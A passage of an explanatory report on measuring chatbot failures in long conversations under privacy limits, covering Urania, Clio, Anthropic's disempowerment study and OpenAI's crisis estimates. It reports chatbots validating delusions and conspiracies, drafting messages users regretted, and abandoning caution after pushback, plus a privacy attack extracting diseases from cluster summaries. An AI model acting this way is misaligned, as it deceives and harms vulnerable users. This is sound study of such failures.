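Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Finally, a language model writes the cluster's name and description using only those keywords, not the conversations or their summaries. A conversation can therefore affect the description only through the noisy keyword counts and cluster centres.

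Clio's code is not public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version without privacy noise and ran it and Urania on a public collection of a million chats. They treated the simplified Clio's topics as correct and measured what share of them Urania also found. The table gives their results and uses their labels. Its ε is the sum of the budgets for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

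| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the private clustering step, which placed some centres so far from the data that no conversations were assigned to them. They could not determine which kinds of conversation disappeared.

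Even the strongest of these settings gives a weak formal guarantee. At ε = 5, a result can be up to 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it, and at ε = 17 the limit is about 24 million. This much noise can still hinder a real attacker. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at ε = 25, the share of confident extractions that were correct fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models, because the noise sometimes put a random disease into a description. At ε = 50, it was 65%. They say such large values of ε would probably give too little protection in the worst case.

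The descriptions also lose detail. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio placed the conversation in "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania placed it in "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A specific word such as "Russian" may not be on the keyword list.

When language models compared the two systems' summaries, they preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence that its summaries are good, since a model that scored each system's summaries separately gave both an average below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more sensitive to the missing detail.

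Google has since used Urania on real traffic to study what people ask Nano Banana, its image generator, to make (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). Broad themes may be enough for that purpose, but a long-interaction failure needs a more specific description. For the woman's conversation, the model might pick keywords such as "nutrition" and "weddings", and the cluster description would not show that the chatbot had contradicted its own warning. An analyst could add a keyword for that, but only by anticipating the failure.

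*SHIP* (2026), which uses Urania as a baseline for a newer private method, points out that earlier work mostly handles each attribute separately and publishes noisy counts for each. One table might then give the number of conversations at each length and another the number of failures, but neither would show whether the failures happened in the long conversations.

### Five cases in a million

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous diet advice, after an earlier warning sign, in 1 of every 200,000 conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 5 such cases. Even if every summary described the failure perfectly and all 5 cases formed their own cluster, a minimum cluster size of 50, the value Annamalai and colleagues used in their experiments, would remove it.

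A private count avoids the threshold. An analyst could ask a yes-or-no question about every conversation and publish the number of "yes" answers with noise added. If each account contributed only one conversation, ε = 1 would require noise of scale 1. For a true count of 5, the published figure would probably lie between 2 and 8. This estimate is crude, but it would suggest that the failure exists.

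If an account may contribute up to m conversations and the guarantee has to cover the whole account, removing it could lower the count by as much as m. The noise therefore has to grow to scale m/ε. Urania applies the same rule to keywords. Each conversation can add up to five, so the noise on the keyword counts has scale 5/ε.

With m = 50 and ε = 1, the noise scale is 50, so the published count would be within about 150 of the true count 95% of the time. That is too much noise to detect 5 cases: the published count would be 5 or more about half the time if the true count were 5, and about 46% of the time if it were 0. Only a failure with at least around 150 cases in the million conversations, or 1 in 6,700, would stand out clearly.

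Urania avoids this drawback by protecting single conversations. Its guarantee limits what the output reveals about any one chat, but it is much weaker for someone with 50 chats in the data. If each chat has ε = 1, the combined limit for all 50 is ε = 50, which allows an output to be about 5 × 10^21 times as likely with that person's chats as without them. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

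### Why following a user costs more

An analyst could reduce the noise by capping how many conversations each account contributes. With a cap of 2, the noise in the example would shrink from scale 50 to scale 2. But the cap would discard 48 of a heavy user's 50 conversations, and heavy users are the most likely to have the long histories in which these failures develop. The man who wrote about losing his job on Monday and his sleeping tablets on Thursday would be counted only if the cap happened to keep both conversations.

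A more promising approach is to count the accounts that received dangerous information from the chatbot after an earlier conversation mentioned suicidal thoughts. Each person would add at most 1 to the total, however many conversations they had, so the noise would have scale 1 and 5 affected accounts would be visible again.

That approach requires someone to link each person's conversations before counting, and differential privacy protects only the final output. The linked histories would be stored inside the company, where an employee, a hacker or a court might reach them. The analyst would also have to specify the failure beforehand, which gives up the open-ended search that Clio was built for.

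A single total also doesn't show how a failure develops. To find out whether a chatbot becomes less safe the longer someone uses it, an analyst might want a figure for each of the first 50 weeks. One person could affect all 50 figures, so protecting that person at ε = 1 would require noise of scale 50 on each one. That noise would hide most of the detail the study needs, unless the analyst had many more affected users or accepted a weaker guarantee.

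Anthropic rated each conversation separately when it searched 1.5 million conversations for disempowering patterns. That approach avoids these drawbacks but cannot connect the man's two chats.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The alternative to aggregation is to hand over the transcripts with identifying details removed. A US court ordered OpenAI to do this in 16 combined copyright lawsuits brought by The New York Times, other newspapers and authors. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organisations first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, or 0.5% of those it had kept, and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

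Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. Wang reasoned that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' text were also relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works. Safety researchers need unselected conversations for a similar reason, since outsiders can't tell what is missing from a sample that the company has filtered itself.

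Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found sufficient protection in the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order that governs how the parties handle the evidence. He also noted that users had voluntarily submitted their messages to OpenAI.

OpenAI had argued that each log was a complete conversation with many exchanges. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, an article on the French site Developpez, it compared this to overhearing a whole private discussion rather than a five-second clip. Because the logs are complete, they are intrusive but also useful for finding failures in long interactions. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, 20 million logs would contain about 100 cases of the dangerous diet advice, and a reader could compare the early warning with the later plan in each one.

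The people in those logs have weaker protection than the people in a Clio cluster. A smaller sample exposes fewer users but does not protect those still in it. If ChatGPT conversations resembled the Claude conversations in Tamkin and colleagues' audit, about 2 million of the 20 million would contain identifying information before removal. A removal process that missed 1% of those would leave identifying information in 20,000 conversations.

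The parties are still disputing the sample. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also claim that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, iXBT). OpenAI denies violating a preservation order. The penalties could bar it from relying on the sample (Moreno, 14 August 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

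Even full transcripts might not expose failures that span several conversations. If OpenAI sampled 0.5% of conversations independently, the chance of including both the man's Monday and Thursday conversations would be 1 in 40,000. To find cases like his, a researcher would need to sample accounts and include every conversation from each one. Removing names would protect those users far less than users with only one conversation in the sample, because months of one person's conversations contain many more details that could identify them.

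## Anthropic's search for disempowering patterns in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to check 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be weakening people's hold on their own beliefs, values and decisions. The Anthropic study looked for harm that builds up within each conversation, and did not link any user's chats together.

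Many of the worst cases in the study are long conversations, so it bears directly on whether this kind of analysis can find failures in long use. The authors published their rating instructions in full, which makes their method easier to criticise than most. Two of the four authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation, including Mrinank Sharma, who ran the analysis.

### What the study measured

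Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. In one of their examples, a man is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince him that the forest is worthless scrubland. It could pressure him into ranking economic needs above conservation, which matters more to him. Or he could be short of time and send a public comment the chatbot wrote that misstates his view.

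The researchers chose a definition of disempowerment that applies to a single situation, partly because privacy rules limited them to single transcripts. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are or what they did after the chat, so the researchers rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could disempower someone, whether or not it did. They compare this to the risk in a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates a risk even when the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. Likewise, a "severe" rating means that a conversation was risky, but doesn't prove that it harmed anyone.

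Disempowerment potential takes three forms. Reality distortion potential arises when Claude could distort a user's beliefs about the facts, including what other people think and feel. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user leaves moral questions to Claude, such as whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential arises when a user leaves Claude decisions or actions that should express the user's own values, such as what to write to an estranged sister.

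Sharma and colleagues also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make it more likely:

- authority projection, in which the user places Claude's judgement above their own;
- attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner;
- reliance and dependency, when the user struggles to function without Claude;
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or isolation.

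Each of the seven scales has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. On the reality scale, the rating is mild if Claude lets a minor error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. On the action scale, a user who asks whether to send a message now is a mild case, and one who outsources many decisions in several areas of life is a severe case. Because the reality scale mostly grades Claude's replies and the others mostly grade the user's behaviour or state, only the reality scale comes close to a direct count of chatbot failures.

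### How Claude rated the conversations

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 62% of that week's conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first screened the 1.5 million conversations. It discarded clearly technical work, factual lookups and conversations in which the user meant harm, with instructions to keep any doubtful cases. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

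Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of those conversations on all seven scales using long written rubrics. Where it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Opus then described what the user and Claude had done, and the researchers clustered these descriptions in Clio's usual way. A language model summarised each cluster, using illustrative phrases in place of verbatim quotations. The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential formed 132 clusters of about 55 conversations each. Opus coded the cluster summaries for features such as how the distortion arose and whether it grew during the conversation.

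Models also helped write the rubrics. Claude summarised conversations that users had sent in as feedback, and the researchers combined clusters of those summaries with their own reasoning to develop the seven scales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed a researcher, generating borderline examples for them to rate until it judged the boundaries clear.

These rubrics would work very unevenly on the three invented cases. The woman who had been skipping meals would probably count as severely vulnerable, because the rubric includes active eating disorders in that category. One of its examples is a user who eats 800 calories a day and asks for meal plans to keep it up. But her vulnerability rating would be the same whether Claude wrote her a meal plan or refused. The plan might get no rating, since it isn't a false claim about the world and one request isn't a pattern of delegation.

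The man's Monday conversation would also count as severe vulnerability. His Thursday question about sleeping tablets looks like a factual lookup, which Haiku had instructions to discard. The cook's restaurant plan might get a moderate rating, since the rubrics give extra weight to large financial decisions. But the rating would not show that a stored note caused the bad advice.

### How common the patterns were

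The table shows approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's post about it.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
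| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. A conversation can show more than one of the three forms, and under the rubrics Opus should rate value and action distortion separately when both are present. The share of conversations with at least one severe form is therefore between 0.076%, if the forms overlap completely, and about 0.14%, if they never overlap.

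Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. The estimate applies Claude's rates to a hypothetical product, and the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (The chart in Anthropic's post gives slightly higher rates of 9.5%, 5.6% and 6.2%, respectively.) Software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, had a rate well below 1%. The average over all traffic is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about their marriage.

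All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential, and the rates generally rose with the factor's severity. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs of actual harm were also more common when the factors were stronger. This is evidence against the flags being random mistakes, which would not concentrate among vulnerable users or in conversations about relationships. It is weaker evidence against systematic mistakes, because Opus rated both the user's vulnerability and the distortion from the same transcript. If Opus tends to read emotional conversations as harmful, both ratings would rise together.

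### Signs of actual harm

Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720 in the sample) and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). It found no signs of actual value judgement distortion.

These figures are based on different definitions. For reality distortion, a user only had to state a false belief with new conviction or say they had acted on one. For action distortion, the user had to act on Claude's guidance and then, in the same conversation, express regret or recognise that the action had gone against their own judgement. A user who sent a message Claude had drafted, lost a friend over it and never returned to the chat would not count. Value distortion also required the user to disown what they had adopted. The count of zero may therefore be due more to how rarely people return to a chatbot to renounce a moral opinion than to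 how rarely they absorb one.

According to the cluster summaries, users in one cluster of about 50 conversations had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. They cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships, and most still believed the theories. In another cluster of similar size, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, and the summary includes the phrase "you made me do stupid things".

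Sharma and colleagues regard the two rates as probable lower bounds, since people may act on bad advice and never mention it. That is plausible, but false alarms would inflate the rates, and the team could test for those only lightly. They adjusted the prompts until Opus agreed with them on a handful of positive examples from feedback data, and they argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many during this process. This is some evidence for the classifier's precision but not for its recall.

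The summary of the conspiracy cluster lists "this makes so much sense" among the signs that users had adopted a belief, even though the rubric gives "that makes sense" as an example of a remark that should not count. Those conversations may also have contained stronger evidence, but nobody outside the company can check.

### What the study shows about length

The summaries of severe cases describe long conversations. Claude validated stories of surveillance and persecution over roughly 30 to 50 or more exchanges. It validated claims to be a time-traveller, a divine incarnation or a "Galactic Commander" over 25 to 200 or more exchanges. In conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and advised waiting three or four hours before replying. The most dependent users consulted it over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, in some cases asking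 whether to shower or eat first. Even the high-stakes Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied were much shorter on average.

This suggests that severe cases are much more common in long conversations, but not by how much. Sharma and colleagues publish no rates by conversation length, either in the paper or in its appendices on the classifiers, the dataset and the trend over time. If 2% of all conversations ran beyond 30 exchanges and 60% of the severe cases came from those, the risk in a long conversation would be 30 times the average. Calculating that risk requires both numbers. Anthropic could have published this comparison with almost no extra work, because ordinary code can count turns.

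The ranges are also uncertain, because they appear in summaries that a model wrote and the authors don't report checking them against actual turn counts. The ranges don't separate severe cases from moderate ones either. A moderate cluster about reading romantic interest into ambiguous signals spans 10 to 200 or more exchanges, and one about family disputes spans 40 to 200 or more.

The rubrics tie severity to conversation length. For value judgements, a moderate rating describes a user who "regularly" consults Claude on them, and a severe rating describes one who does so systematically. A two-message chat is too short for regular consultation. Moderate action distortion typically requires the user to ask Claude what to do at least three times. Many examples of severe cases mention 30, 40 or 50 or more messages, though Opus was told to treat these counts as illustrations, not thresholds. A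 short conversation can still be rated moderate or severe, for instance when Claude confirms an extremely implausible belief with a great deal at stake, or when it writes a political news article in one go (one moderate cluster consists of such articles). But the scales would produce some link between length and severity even if Claude behaved identically from the first message to the last.

The rubrics also make single late failures harder to find because they required Opus to consider how densely a problem occurred. One instance every five to ten messages was a high density, while one in more than 20 messages was generally not a pattern unless the conversation was very long or the stakes very high. The starvation plan at turn 108 is a single instance after a hundred turns of harmless talk. It might still count because of its stakes, but the scales suit sustained patterns far better than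 one dangerous reply at the end of a long conversation.

Even perfect counts of harmful conversations by length would not show whether Claude's replies get worse over the course of a conversation. If Claude gave a harmful reply one time in a thousand at every point in every conversation, about 0.2% of conversations with two replies would contain a harmful one, compared with about 10% of those with a hundred replies. To show that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, a study has to compare the share of replies that are harmful early and late in the conversation.

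### Escalating conversations

The study's most direct evidence of change within conversations comes from its analysis of how they developed. Most conversations involving reality distortion escalated, either by extending to further beliefs or by producing an increasingly distorted picture. Most involving value judgements were stable, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as users repeatedly asking for moral verdicts on one situation. Most with action distortion potential were also stable, as users returned for the next script at each decision, but a substantial number escalated.

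Opus judged this from the cluster summaries, not the conversations themselves. It marked each cluster as escalating or stable, and the researchers weighted the answers by cluster size. When Opus marked a cluster as escalating, all of its roughly 55 conversations counted as escalating. By then, models had described each conversation, assigned it to a cluster and summarized the cluster. During development, the researchers noticed that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

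The wording of the summaries gives another reason for caution. The appendix's six further summaries of reality distortion all describe users who "escalated", but none of the six for value judgements contains the word. The difference may be real, or it may come partly from the instructions that produced the descriptions. Under the reality rubric, increasingly confident speculation that a user gradually accepts also counts as distortion, so conversations that escalate are more likely to enter the group in which Sharma and colleagues then measured escalation.

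If the pattern is real, it could arise in two ways. A user might make bolder and bolder claims while Claude agrees as readily at message 2 as at message 80. Claude would then be failing from the start, and an ordinary test with one or two messages could find the problem. Or Claude might resist at first and give way later, which only a long test would reveal. Anthropic's researchers describe the dominant pattern as a loop in which users seek validation, Claude provides it and users build on it, which is consistent with both explanations.

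One severe cluster suggests that Claude's caution can erode during a conversation. In conversations about medical pseudoscience, such as the denial that HIV exists, the summary describes Claude "abandoning epistemic caution after user pushback" over 6 to 150 exchanges. Salmani and Lewis saw similar erosion in openly downloadable models under pressure. If this summary is accurate, erosion also happens with people who aren't testing the model, and it can happen within six exchanges.

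### How far to trust the ratings

Sharma and colleagues tested the screening by running both the Haiku screener and the full Opus classifiers on 5,000 feedback conversations. Haiku screened out about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe, and a larger share of the mild ones. This loss is tolerable because it would make the true rates only slightly higher than the published ones. But the test treated Opus's ratings as the truth, so it can't detect cases that both models missed.

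To check Opus's ratings, the researchers chose 50 English-language feedback conversations, oversampling those that an earlier classifier had rated severe. One person rated each conversation on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's rating was within one level of the person's in 337 cases (96%), which the paper reports as over 95% agreement. The two ratings matched exactly in 260 cases (74%).

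Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who chose levels at random would meet it between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the person's rating. One who always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The standard also counts moderate and severe as agreeing, though confusing them is the mistake that matters most for the headline numbers. About 13,300 conversations in the sample had moderate action distortion potential and about 250 had severe. If Opus had rated just 2% of the truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for all the severe cases it reported. The count of severe reality distortion is less sensitive to this error, since moderate cases were only about five times as common, but rating one in ten of them as severe would still produce over half of the severe ratings.

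The boundary between moderate and severe is blurred even in Anthropic's own examples. Its post describes Claude confirming, without caveats, that a user has a self-diagnosed rare disease as severe, while the rubric rates repeated, overconfident support for a self-diagnosis of ADHD as moderate. Both ratings are defensible, so two careful raters could easily disagree.

Only one person supplied the human ratings, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. If that person was also the researcher Sonnet interviewed for the rubrics, the test mainly shows how well Opus matches that researcher's judgement. Fifty conversations are also too few to estimate how often Opus flags a harmless one, particularly because the researchers overrepresented serious cases in the set. The published confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for actual reality distortion, account for random sampling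 error but not for errors in the ratings.

Privacy rules help to explain why the test was so small and drew on feedback data. When users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on Claude.ai, they share the conversation with Anthropic, and staff may then read it. Nobody read the 1.5 million conversations, so the team tested the classifiers on conversations with user feedback and then applied them to a set that mostly had none. *Who's in Charge?* is in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning, but outside experts can judge only its method and published rubrics because the transcripts remain private.

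Two findings show the classifiers making mistakes. Opus rated 539 conversations as moderate or severe for authority projection, and in the second most common type the user was the master and Claude the servant, which the rubric expressly rates as none. In some of these conversations, the only sign was a code comment such as "Problem solved, my master". Severe authority projection was also more common than moderate, which happened on no other scale, perhaps because one dramatic title was enough for the top rating. The clustering revealed these errors without anyone reading a transcript, which is a strength of combining ratings with open-ended descriptions.

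Raters cannot detect some errors from a transcript alone. The reality scale counts confident claims about other people's motives as distortion, and in one cluster of conversations Claude agreed that a user's spouse was abusive after hearing only the user's side. Some of those spouses presumably were abusive, so the user's beliefs may have been correct even though Claude was overconfident.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their classifiers sometimes get conversations wrong, and they warn against reading their results as precise estimates of how common disempowerment is. The evidence that these patterns exist and are concentrated in personal conversations is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

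### A rising trend in the feedback data

To look for changes over time, the researchers used feedback conversations, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. They took about 43,000 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025 and fewer from November, 563,612 in total, and rated them with the same classifiers. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by the end of the period. Signs of actual reality distortion rose to about 1% in August 2025 and then partly fell back.

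Personal subjects became more common in the feedback during the year, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within the six riskiest subject areas. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but it took several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have produced a jump. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or that different people had begun leaving feedback. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have declined as the models improved, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of the feedback. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

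Longer conversations could also explain the rise. The classifiers rated every turn up to the message the user clicked on. If those conversations grew longer during 2025, scores would rise on scales that are sensitive to repeated instances, even if Claude's replies had stayed the same. The analysis doesn't adjust for length.

### Why approval ratings mislead

In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of all rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This pattern held for all three forms of disempowerment and across subject areas.

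Users' ratings were different when conversations showed signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users had acted against their own judgement were rated far below average, but this was almost guaranteed because the definition required regret or something close to it. Those with signs of actual value distortion were also rated below average, but this result deserves little weight because the team had found no positive examples to test that classifier on. Users who had adopted false beliefs didn't know that anything had gone wrong, and they kept giving above-average ratings.

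This makes user ratings a poor way to find failures. A company that looked for harm in its thumbs-down ratings would find people who regretted a message they had sent, but miss people who now believed their neighbours were spying on them. It could also take false reassurance from the overall share of thumbs-up ratings, which rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025 while disempowerment potential became more common.

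Developers also use human preferences in training, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will like and scores the chatbot's replies. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would push Claude towards disempowering replies. They had Opus write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 that most often drew them from Haiku when it was instructed to validate the user and give firm orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each conversation. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, its top-scoring reply would be disempowering more often when chosen from a larger set.

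The rate barely changed. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies therefore did not reproduce the bias in the raw clicks, but it did not correct the problem either. The test has limits, since the prompts were artificial and the authors found that the model grading the replies was inconsistent, but it gives companies no reason to expect ordinary preference training to remove these patterns.

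### What a single transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues say that studying only single conversations is a consequential limitation, because it often becomes clear only in a later conversation whether someone acted on Claude's advice. They recommend analysing several sessions together and interviewing users. They also expect small distortions to compound as decisions based on a false belief lead people into situations that reflect it, which a single chat would not show.

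The problem affects some scales much more than others. A rater can judge from one transcript whether Claude confirmed a delusion, but dependence is about how often someone comes back. The rubric's examples of moderate dependence include a user who discussed a troubled relationship in 15 to 20 conversations over three months, and one who turned to the chatbot three or four times a week for six months. Opus could recognise either pattern only if the user mentioned it. The attachment rubric includes a note about this limit, and the rater is told to look for remarks such as "I keep coming back".

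The method therefore detects people who talk about their dependence but misses dependent people who don't mention it. It also picks out users who carry their own records from chat to chat. One cluster describes people who kept memory documents, shared journals and naming rules so that the same AI companion would persist across conversations. Their history was visible because they had pasted it in. When a product's memory feature carries the history over instead, the evidence may never appear in the transcript.

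Anthropic's post describes a similar gap in its safeguards, which at the time worked mainly on individual exchanges and could miss behaviour that develops over time. The post suggests that studying disempowerment user by user could help. Such an analysis would also show how many people were behind these rates. The roughly 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential might have come from as many people, each having one such conversation that week, or from a much smaller number who returned every day.

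## OpenAI's estimates of crisis signs and emotional reliance in ChatGPT

OpenAI has counted people, whereas Anthropic's search for disempowering patterns counted conversations, so the number of people involved is unknown. In 2025, OpenAI published a study that followed several thousand heavy ChatGPT users over three months. Later that year, it estimated what share of all users show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional attachment to the chatbot in a given week. It did not publish the error rates of the classifiers behind these figures. When a pattern is this rare, a small error rate can affect the result more than the true prevalence does, especially for the people who write the most.

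### Twenty-five classifiers and no readers

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examines how often people turn to ChatGPT for emotional reasons, such as comfort or company. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collaborated on the work, but only OpenAI's staff analysed the production traffic. The researchers expected emotional use to be most common in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with the chatbot, so they studied text transcripts of conversations in that mode.

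The team wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or fragile self-esteem, or dependence on the chatbot. Twelve narrower ones cover the user's messages, for example whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions. Six cover the chatbot's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey" or claims to be sentient, and two cover an exchange between the user and the chatbot.

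A narrow classifier ran only if a related broad one had returned yes; otherwise the program recorded a no. This saved computing time, because most conversations have little emotional content. It probably also prevented some false flags, since both classifiers had to be wrong to flag a harmless conversation. But if the broad classifier missed a conversation, the narrow one missed it too.

The classifiers made about 36 million judgements on more than 3 million conversations, and no staff read the conversations. The program kept only the labels, which it attached to each user's internal identifier. It doesn't write descriptions, so private details can't leak through them as they did in the attack on a copy of Clio. But a fixed list of questions can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. And three months of one person's labels for loneliness and dependence are still an individual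 record, even without a name or a transcript.

The researchers then linked the labels to survey answers. A pop-up on ChatGPT's website asked heavy users and a random group of voice users 11 multiple-choice questions, including whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. Of the 4,076 people who answered, about 400 held more than 80% of their conversations in English, the only language the team analysed. Those who called ChatGPT a friend more often triggered both the broad classifiers and the narrower ones for affection and seeking support.

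Comparing the classifiers' labels with what people say about themselves is a useful check that doesn't require anyone to read a chat. The comparison suggests that the labels pick up real differences between groups, but it doesn't measure their precision or recall, and people who answer a pop-up may differ from other users. Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples and present the results as descriptive statistics, not as accurate labels for individual conversations.

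### Following the heaviest users

Users joined the heavy-user group if they were among the 1,000 people who sent the most Advanced Voice messages on any day, and they stayed in it for the rest of the study. On average, this group triggered every classifier more often than the random group did, and it triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

The differences among heavy users were larger. Phang and colleagues took about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English and calculated the share of each person's conversations that set off each classifier. For most classifiers, most people were at or near zero. Rates rose steeply in the top tenth and exceeded 50% for a few people. These people would barely affect a platform-wide average, but they are the ones a study of long use most needs to find.

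To see whether people changed, the team fitted a straight line to the daily share of flagged conversations for each user with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the group. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small number sloped upwards. Neither Clio nor the disempowerment study could have produced this result, because it requires linking one person's conversations over weeks.

The downward slopes are hard to interpret because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and the team did not observe the weeks before it. If emotional use peaks along with total use, many people would drift back towards their usual level afterwards whatever ChatGPT did. The upward slopes can't be attributed to ChatGPT either, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because the data contain nothing about users' lives outside the product. Someone whose marriage is ending might talk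 to any chatbot more emotionally each week.

A separate randomised trial with 981 participants found that those who spent more time with ChatGPT over 28 days were lonelier and socialised less at the end, but the trial did not assign how much time each person spent using ChatGPT.

### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of crisis signs and emotional reliance across all of ChatGPT. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, which included writing guides to what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like and how the chatbot should respond.

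| Pattern | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. This gave 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. Adding these figures would count some people more than once, because OpenAI says that some users show more than one kind of risk. The share with at least one is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap, which is 1.2 to 3 million people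 a week.

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a single message can be enough to count a user. Comparing the two shares roughly shows how concentrated the messages are. If the average user sent 25 messages a week (an invented figure), 1,000 users would send 25,000. Of these, 0.03%, or 7.5, would show heightened attachment. They would come from 1.5 people, so each would send about five a week. The same calculation gives between three and four for psychosis or mania. It doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted users with explicit signs of planning or intent but messages with any sign of suicidal thoughts, including implicit ones.

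The man in the earlier example wrote on Monday that he couldn't see the point of going on. That message would probably count towards the 0.05%, but he might not count towards the 0.15%, since he mentioned no plan. His Thursday question about sleeping tablets might count towards neither figure. OpenAI's estimates would leave out the woman who was skipping meals unless she also showed one of the three patterns, because they don't cover eating disorders.

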